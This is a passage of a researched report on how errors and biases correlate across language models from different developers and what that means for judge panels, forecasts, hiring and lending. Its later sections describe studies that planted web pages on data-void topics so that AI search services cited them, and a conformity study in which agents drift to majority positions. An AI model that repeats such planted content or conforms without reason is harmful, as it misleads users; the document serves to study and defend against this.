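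A shared slant can act as correlation or as bias, depending on who is being rated. In a study of companies from all over the world, a shared dislike of Venezuelan companies makes the models' errors rise and fall together, which raises r. For a bank that lends only in Venezuela, the same dislike is a constant bias, which r doesn't measure because correlation doesn't depend on the average error.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a bias of this kind. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored other models' diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The average agreed well with panels of medical experts but was consistently stricter. The researchers later calibrated the scores against 300 expert ratings, which can remove a constant bias, whereas adding a fourth, equally strict model could not have.

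### Majority votes

For yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation alone doesn't determine how accurate a panel's majority is. The table shows how often the majority is wrong when each model is wrong 20% of the time.

| Pattern of errors | One model | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Correlation 0.6, models often give one common answer | 20% | 16% | 13% |
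| Correlation 0.6, some questions mislead all models | 20% | 22% | 26% |

In the second row, all the models give the same answer to 60% of the questions, as if one model had answered for all, and answer the rest independently. A larger panel helps a little, but its error rate can't fall below 0.6 × 20% = 12%.

In the third row, 29% of the questions are misleading. Each model independently gets 68% of those wrong and makes no mistakes on the others. The accuracy and correlation are the same as in the second row, but the majority now does worse than a single model. Adding models lowers its accuracy further, because when each model is more likely to be wrong than right on a question, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority. If a shared slant against a company is strong enough to make most verdicts about it wrong, majority voting will make an already frequent error nearly certain.

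The effective number of opinions can therefore be a misleading guide to how reliable a majority vote is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) changed the answer key on a fifth of the items so that a group of models with a similar weakness failed together. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority had become less reliable.

### A second opinion as an alarm

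Many users check a model's answer by asking a second model, and look more closely if the two disagree. When both models are wrong, this check catches the error only if their wrong answers differ. On four-choice questions, wrong answers chosen at random would differ 67% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, the check would catch the error in only 40% of those cases.

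The alarm works better than that overall because the second model may also be right. For example, two models might each be 80% accurate on four-choice questions.

| | Independent errors, random wrong answers | Error correlation 0.5, same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second model is also wrong when the first is | 20% | 60% |
| Disagreement reveals the first model's error | 93% | 64% |
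| Shared answer is wrong when the models agree | 2% | 9% |

When the models agree, the chance that their answer is wrong falls from 20% to 9%, even though their errors are correlated. But a user who assumes the errors are independent will think the chance is 2%. Most of the gap between 9% and 2% comes from the models failing on the same questions, and less comes from their choosing the same wrong option.

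The overlap can be larger than in this example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Comparing two models' answers would therefore reveal only about 13% of the questions they both got wrong. On yes-or-no questions it would reveal none, because two wrong answers are always the same.

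When a user compares two models' ratings, the warning sign is a difference between the scores. A bias that both models share cancels out of that difference, so the comparison can't detect it.

### Panels of judge models

The best direct evidence about panels comes from judge models, because researchers can check their verdicts against human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on three tasks about the meaning of sentences and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In a fourth task, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with the result predicted for independent judges.

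| Task | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. On MNLI, all nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of these unanimous answers (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Weighting the judges by accuracy or by estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges.

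The prediction allows for some items being harder than others, but it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. An item that is clear to people but misleading to models counts as easy, so part of the gap may come from such items.

Very large panels don't do much better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* estimates that a panel of 32 models provides about two independent opinions on the same three language tasks. The 32 models also matched the spread of 100 people's answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

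Current models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
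| All of these | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different developers were, if anything, more alike in their errors than three models from Google. They made only about 30 errors each, so the correlation between their errors is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). Adding weaker models more than doubled the effective number of independent opinions but made the majority vote slightly less accurate. The effective number can rise while accuracy falls because its formula assumes equally good models.

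Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, the correction that removed much of the excess agreement on exam leaderboards, but here it changed almost nothing. They measured difficulty by the errors of the small open-weight models, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with the errors of the leading models. Difficulty for a small model is apparently a poor predictor of difficulty for GPT-5.6, so this adjustment is a weak test.

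Other evidence favours panels. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) selects a different jury for each item and reports that this beats both the best single judge and several fixed juries on every task. On one task, a plain average of all the judges scored 0.58, less than the best single judge (0.63), while a weighted average scored 0.65. The best judge also varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at checking whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest at checking whether it was complete.

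This last result is the main practical argument for a panel. A user needs labels to identify the best single judge and might pick the worst without them, which a panel at least protects against. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, but someone choosing one of the 15 without labels could have done much worse than either.

### Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

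In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) makes the stronger claim that three models from different developers act as "a single oracle with noise". Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

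The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro estimates the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3. The formula above gives 1.2 when using the average correlation of 0.77.

These correlations don't show that the models share a slant, because all three errors contain the same outcome. Suppose that an event has a true probability π, and that model i forecasts π + uᵢ, where the noise uᵢ is independent between models and has variance v. With o as the outcome, the error is

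(π + uᵢ) − o = (π − o) + uᵢ.

The first part is the same for every forecaster and has variance π(1 − π). The correlation between two models' errors is therefore

π(1 − π) / (π(1 − π) + v).

At π = 0.5 and a noise of 0.15 (so v = 0.0225), the errors of two unbiased forecasters with nothing in common except the event would have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.2725 = 0.92. This is higher than the error correlation of any pair in the study.

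Spiro doesn't correct for this. The paper compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on these same questions. After removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the paper finds a correlation of 0.78, but the shared outcome affects that figure just as much.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.084 for the Metaculus community and between 0.161 and 0.183 for the models. If the community's forecasts were close to the true probabilities, about 0.084 of each model's squared error came from chance in the outcomes. Subtracting that amount from the models' variances and covariances is a rough correction that lowers the average correlation to about 0.5 and raises the effective number to about 1.5. Some of the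 remaining correlation may come from news that the community could follow and the models never saw, which is a shared gap in knowledge rather than a slant.

The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a yes by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Over 568 questions, luck in the outcomes would typically shift these averages by only about two points. Averaging the three forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

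Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had passed to people. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before the release with those from February 2023 or later. The community's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved towards the eventual outcome. After controlling for the outcome, Spiro found that the models' influence was small and not statistically significant (0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Metaculus forecasters have little reason to copy the models because they forecast better than the models do. Whether the bias passes to less expert users remains untested.

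A third test compared average errors across five subjects, such as technology and health. The models' pattern closely resembled the community's pattern before ChatGPT (0.87) but not its later pattern (−0.28). Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases. That is plausible, but here too, shared outcomes alone could make the earlier resemblance look stronger. About three quarters of the questions behind the models' pattern came from the earlier period, so the models were largely scored against the same events as the earlier forecasters, but mostly not the same events as the later ones.

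### Ratings of school lessons

In their lesson study, Hardy and Kim could compare a panel's ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. The lessons came from fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classes in four American school districts. The models read transcripts and rated aspects of the teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with pupils' mistakes. The experts had instead watched the lessons on video.

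That difference may partly explain why the models agreed more with one another than with the experts. But the models also distinguished less between aspects of teaching than the experts did, so a model that rated a lesson highly on one aspect tended to rate it highly on the others. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share a general idea of good teaching, perhaps from pretraining.

The researchers then tried panels that gave more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, and panels that kept only the ratings on which three models agreed. Neither kind brought the ratings closer to what pupils had learned, and both often made the match worse, especially for handling mistakes and managing behaviour. The formulas predict this when models share a bias, because averaging removes each model's peculiarities but keeps what the models have in common. Here, what they had in common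 was a poor guide to learning. The measure of learning is noisy, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Models that see each other's answers

The calculations so far assume that each model answers alone. In many agent systems, models see what the others have said, which can make their answers less independent than if each had answered alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that chose between two positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' positions and then picked its own. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of positions.

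Let m be the share of agents that support position A minus the share that support B. The probability that an agent picks A was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an evenly divided group picks A 60% of the time. If 80% of the group supports B, it picks A only 12% of the time. A group that starts out with such a majority for B will tend to stay there, although every agent in it leans towards A.

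This happens only when conformity is strong enough (β above 1) and the bias, h, is weak enough. At β = 2, the limit for h is 0.27. Both conditions held for more than 60% of the pairs of positions with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% with GPT-5 mini. Larger models generally conformed more than smaller ones from the same family.

Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the study doesn't show what happens when models from different developers are mixed. Mixing may not help much, because most pairs of models had positively correlated biases, even across developers. The agents also saw only positions without arguments, and an agent that sees good reasons might be right to change its mind. Still, a user who wants several opinions should collect them before any model sees another's answer.

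### Choosing models that err differently

If models' errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this and shows why the rule fails when errors are correlated. The most accurate models often fail on the same questions, so a weaker model that makes different errors can add more than another strong one.

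*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested this by searching for panels of five and seven judges, starting with the most accurate judges and replacing at most two. The panels it found were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and 25% to 56% more diverse by its own measure. The judges it removed ranked among the top six in accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. It scored the panels on the same items it used to choose them, so some of the gain in accuracy may be luck.

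Such a search needs an answer key, which opinions about companies or politicians usually lack. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a method that works without one. They collected answers to 100 open-ended questions from 38 models and measured how well pairs of answers compress together. With C(x) as the compressed length of answer x, and xy as the two answers joined together, the distance is

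(C(xy) − min[C(x), C(y)]) / max[C(x), C(y)].

If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing the first alone, so the distance between them is small. The researchers then scrambled the characters and subtracted the distance expected from the scrambled texts, leaving only differences in how the answers were put together.

Pairs of models that were further apart by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest (a correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and for similarity of meaning). The researchers then compared panels of five models, chosen to be as diverse as possible, with equally capable random panels. Majority votes by the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the random panels. Nobody has yet tested whether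 the method also finds models with different opinions of named people, organizations and groups.

Choosing a panel by measured differences in this way is more promising than choosing it by developer, but where trusted answers exist, checking the panel against them is better still. Hossain and colleagues recommend a sample of about 100 to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. On eight sets of factual claims, neither of their two special voting rules beat a plain majority overall.

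### Training models that err differently

Developers could also train their models to make different errors. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) trains parallel streams of computation within a single model to differ from one another, so that the model makes up fewer facts. This method may make one developer's model more reliable, but it isn't designed to make that model differ from another developer's.

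Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how far training can reduce the chance that several models are all wrong about the same person. Their theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models. If each of k models learns from its own independent data and is wrong about a person with probability q, all of them are wrong with probability qᵏ. For three models with q = 5%, that is 1 in 8,000.

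Training several models on the same data can help too, if the errors come mainly from random choices during training. The researchers use learners that are replicable, meaning that with the same random choices, they nearly always make the same prediction about a person from different samples of data. Let ρ be the highest probability that two samples lead to different predictions. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of all samples, k runs with fresh random choices are all wrong with a probability of at most

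(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three runs, the bound is 0.2³ = 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Such learners need much more data than ordinary ones, so with only a few models it is usually better to split the data between them.

Neither approach helps when the information is missing. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. Every model trained on such a sample may reject the group's members, however many models there are. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce this kind of joint failure. Similarly, if the web mentions a small company only in connection with an old scandal, models trained on those pages won't learn what the company has done since, even if ten different developers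 train them.

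## Consequences for institutions and for those being judged

An applicant whom one firm's model underrates can apply to another firm, but this helps only if the other firm's model ranks applicants differently. Kim and colleagues simulated such a job market with the 20 models and 60 résumés from their hiring study. Every firm offered the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest.

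### Applicants whom no firm interviews

When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random and independently, the expected share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If they had all used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview.

The share rose somewhat when the firms used only models from one company, or only the latest models from five companies. But both increases were small compared with the effect of a single shared model.

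Firms that rank at random also interview people who can't do the job, so the 0.3% is not a sensible target. Twenty firms with perfect judgement would all interview the same quarter of applicants and turn away the other 75%. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and the simulation doesn't count how many of them deserved an interview.

### How a shared ranking can help applicants

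*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) argues that applicants can be better off on average when all firms use the same ranking. In the paper's model, the number of jobs is fixed and every job is filled. If all firms reject one person, someone else is hired instead, so the number of people without work is the same however firms rank applicants.

Using one shared score changes who gets which job. An applicant who passes at one firm passes at every firm and can choose the one they prefer, whereas the same applicant might pass only at a less preferred firm if each firm used a separate score.

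In a hypothetical case that illustrates the trade-off, 25 firms have room for half of the applicants. The applicants' quality and the errors in the firms' scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The table shows the prospects of a strong applicant, one point better than average.

| Chance of | All firms share one score | Each firm has its own score |
|---|---|---|
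| Getting a job | 84% | 99% |
| Getting a job at the favourite firm | 84% | 17% |
| Getting a job if every score is also one point too low | 50% | 47% |

The shared score makes strong applicants much more likely to get a job at their favourite firm, but it leaves one in six of them without a job. With separate scores, an unlucky error at one firm hardly matters, because 24 other firms score the applicant separately.

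The last row adds a shared slant, such as a bias against the applicant's university that lowers every firm's score by a point. Separate scores don't protect against this slant. Peng and Garg say their results don't address biases that monoculture makes widespread. Firms that use models from different developers fall between the two columns, since their models' errors partly overlap.

The argument also depends on the number of places being fixed. A college will fill its seats, but a bank doesn't have to make a set number of loans. If every bank's model underrates small firms in one region, the banks may lend less there without any other borrower gaining.

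Kim and colleagues tested the theory in simulated markets where 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. As predicted, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, when all firms used the same model. Sharing a model also helped people who could apply to only a few firms. With a shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

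The firms did worst when they all used one model and best when they used the latest models. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix, but the firms still did better with them because they were more accurate. A firm that chooses a weaker model just to be different may therefore hire weaker candidates.

### What readers learn from one model

People who use models to read up on a subject may all learn the same few things. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) found that search results were at least 18.7% more varied than answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 15.7% less varied than search. A University of Copenhagen press release on the paper, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and reports that even the most varied of 27 models gives at least 18.7% less varied information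 than Google.

The researchers asked each model about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 different wordings. They split the answers into about 70 million single claims and grouped the claims that meant the same. With pᵢ as the share of claims in group i, the diversity score is

D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of its output and the other three make up 10% each, D falls to 2.6. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 per topic, and the top 40 Google results averaged 3,110.

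A person who reads three search results won't see all that variety, and false claims count towards the score as much as true ones. Newer models gave more varied answers in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, so the trend is also better than the headline result suggests. Models gave considerably more varied answers when they could use search results.

All of this concerns variety within one model. If two developers' models each make 2,600 different claims, all equally often, their pooled score is 2,600 when the claims are the same and 5,200 when none overlap. Wright and colleagues scored each model separately, so their comparison with Google doesn't show how much variety a reader gains from a second developer's model.

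One of their results suggests that a second model may not supply information from local-language sources that the first one misses. They compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local ones more for none. These are averages over models from several developers, and the questions were in English.

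### Planting a page for several chatbots

Search results make answers more varied, but they also give outsiders a quick way to influence several developers' products at once. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted articles about it on public platforms. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search services cited the articles. The ten included ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek.

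The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. On other invented topics, a single article on a site that the services often cite had more effect than 20 posts on sites they seldom cite. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. The researchers also paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and one service cited one of them within the hour.

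For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, known as data voids, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when the page was on a site that search engines had already indexed or that the researchers had submitted for indexing. The models gave a warning for only about 27% of the planted content they cited or used.

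Switching vendors offered little protection. The researchers could rule out that the choice of model halved the odds of success, but not that it had a smaller effect. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. Similar success rates don't prove that the same pages fooled all three models, but the test by Liu and colleagues shows that one campaign can reach most services.

Both studies chose subjects with little or no competing coverage. A planted page about Toyota would have to compete with millions of others, while a small supplier, like most private individuals, may have no other coverage. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes such a case in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He published a page praising his own hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT and Google's products repeated it within a day. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Futurism.

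A difference between developers may not last, though. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post test of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

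### Training or live search

Planted text can enter a model's answers through its training data or through a search made when a user asks a question. The two routes need different defences but are hard to tell apart, as a dispute about Russian propaganda shows.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in a third of their answers. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a warning that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

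*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found much less. The researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions from two countries, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages, but only two links to the Pravda network.

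Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard counted claims that chatbots repeated together with claims that the chatbots flagged as disinformation. The answers also depend on the type of question. In *Talking points*, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-attributed sources, compared with 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

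Alyukov and colleagues attribute the models' citations of Pravda sites to missing coverage rather than successful manipulation of training data. All 34 answers that cited the sites responded to narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered. If the Pravda network had changed the models through training, its influence should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

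That is a reasonable inference from a small test, but missing coverage and manipulation can occur together, since Guerra and colleagues exploited missing coverage on purpose. Several chatbots supported disinformation in response to the same questions. This matters more to anyone comparing vendors, because a second vendor's chatbot would sometimes have confirmed the first one's error.

Chatbots do well when reliable coverage exists. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six of them about 15 false stories that had spread from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 stories, so these were not data voids.

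None of these audits separates the effect of training from that of live search, because a chatbot with web access can find a page whether or not it was trained on it. The field tests with new pages clearly involved live search, since the pages appeared only days before the questions. The best evidence that training affects answers is still the pretraining experiment with Chinese state news. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in the local language, but that result is only correlational.

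Someone who wants to influence what chatbots say about a small company can do so faster and more cheaply through live search than through training data. Influencing training data takes far more text and time, but the effects are harder to see because the chatbot's answer cites no source. Some developers now filter their training data to prevent this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. However, blocking domains doesn't remove copies on other sites.

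### Testing models on the institution's own cases

Before an institution pays for a second vendor, it can test whether the two vendors' models share a bias that matters to it. A bank could take 100 past loan files, replace the borrower's name with names from different countries or industries, and compare both models' ratings. This applies the entity swap from the sixteen-model audit to the bank's own work.

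With 100 files, ten names and three vendors, the test takes 3,000 queries. If swapping two names typically changes a file's rating by about a point in either direction, the average change across the files has a standard error of 0.1, so a bias of 0.3 points would be detectable.

The test can reveal a bias that all three models share, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It misses errors that don't depend on the name, such as a habit of overrating firms with polished accounts. Someone also has to remove details that identify the borrower and repeat the test whenever a vendor updates its model.

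To find the remaining errors, the bank needs cases with known outcomes. Kim and colleagues recommend checking model judges against known answers for each model they assess, since a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. But a bank knows how a loan turned out only if it granted the loan. If all models underrate a group that the bank has long refused, the bank's records contain few of the good borrowers who would reveal the error.

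### Hiding names and requiring citations

If the test finds a bias, telling the model to ignore names probably won't remove it, as the experiments with news outlets and vendors showed. Hiding the name works better, and in the sixteen-model audit it had little effect on accuracy. It also stops the model from searching for the borrower, so planted pages about that borrower can't affect the rating.

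Hiding names keeps a model from using accurate knowledge as well as prejudice, so a bank that hides a borrower's name must check for past fraud in some other way. It also does not remove any bias about the content itself, such as the models' tendency to pass over right-leaning articles. In a loan file, the borrower's country and industry may be enough to trigger the same shared opinion.

Institutions can also require a model to cite evidence for each claim, which makes errors easier to find, but only if someone opens the sources. A study cited by NPR found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Requiring citations also wouldn't have kept most of the planted pages out of answers. In the test by Guerra and colleagues, 29% of answers used a planted page and cited it, while 1% used one without citing it.

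Chatbots do not reliably say who is behind a source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit in which 48% of 168 election answers from seven chatbots cited partisan sites that look like local newspapers. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

A stricter rule is to give the model a fixed set of documents, such as audited accounts, and accept only claims that it can trace to them. This keeps out planted web pages but takes staff time. It also doesn't remove the evaluative bias that entity swaps measure, because that bias doesn't come from missing evidence.

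### Adding a person or records from outside the web

Another opinion adds the most information when it comes from a different kind of source. If models' errors correlate at 0.6, a bank that adds a sixth model to a panel of five gains only 0.03 of an independent opinion. A loan officer who is as accurate as a model, and whose errors are unrelated to the models', would add a full independent opinion if the bank gave the officer's rating enough weight. Even an officer with twice the error variance would add half of one.

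Loan officers are not fully independent of the models, since they read the same news that models learn from and may hold the same prejudices. An officer who sees the models' rating first may also adopt it. Payment records, site visits and supplier references avoid some of this overlap because they depend less on what people have written about the borrower online. These checks cost more than another query to a model, so a bank might reserve them for large loans and for borrowers whose names the swap test flagged.

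Adding an ordinary web search helps less. It may reveal facts that a model left out, but in NPR's test, search engines exposed users to uncorrected falsehoods more often than chatbots did. A planted page can also reach a person through a search engine, just as it can reach a chatbot.

### Choosing models from different regions

Buyl and colleagues note that a developer's region influences its model's training data, supported languages and moderation rules. A model from another region can therefore give a very different answer to questions about Chinese politics. On shopping and Swedish policy, however, DeepSeek gave much the same answers as American models.

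Live search may add more variety. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese and English-language services largely cite different sites. Services within each group also differ a lot. The table shows what share of the domains they cited had English titles, for questions that were roughly half in Chinese and half in English.

| Service | Domains with English titles |
|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 6% |
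| Doubao (ByteDance) | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 54% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 62% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76% |

By this measure, a bank that already uses ChatGPT would get more new sources from Qwen than from Kimi. New sources aren't necessarily better, and a service that relies on Chinese pages may have little information about a borrower in Ohio.

Choosing models by region can also replace one shared error with another. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Models from several Chinese developers may therefore give the same answer about a dissident. A bank can reasonably use a Chinese model to check an opinion about a Western company, but it shouldn't treat two Chinese models as independent sources on a critic of China's government.

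### Laws and official guidance

New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit hiring algorithms. An audit of one company's tool can show that it gives a group lower scores, but not that the same applicants also fail at every other company. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on correlations between models or on firms that share an algorithm.

A regulator could measure this directly by having many firms' tools rate the same test applications, then counting the applications that every tool rejects. Leaderboards could do something similar without new data, since they already test many models on the same questions. Kim and colleagues encourage leaderboards to track how closely models' errors correlate.

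The European Union's Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users. Maristany de las Casas wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT was close to that threshold, and called on the European Commission to clarify how sanctions against Russian state media apply to chatbots that cite those outlets. Neither this law nor New York's deals with the risk that many institutions depend on similar models.

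*Talking points* also recommends that AI companies build a common list of state-attributed sources and block or label them. The list would help reduce a known source of shared error, but it would give developers one more shared component. If it wrongly included an independent newspaper, that newspaper could disappear from every company's chatbot at once.
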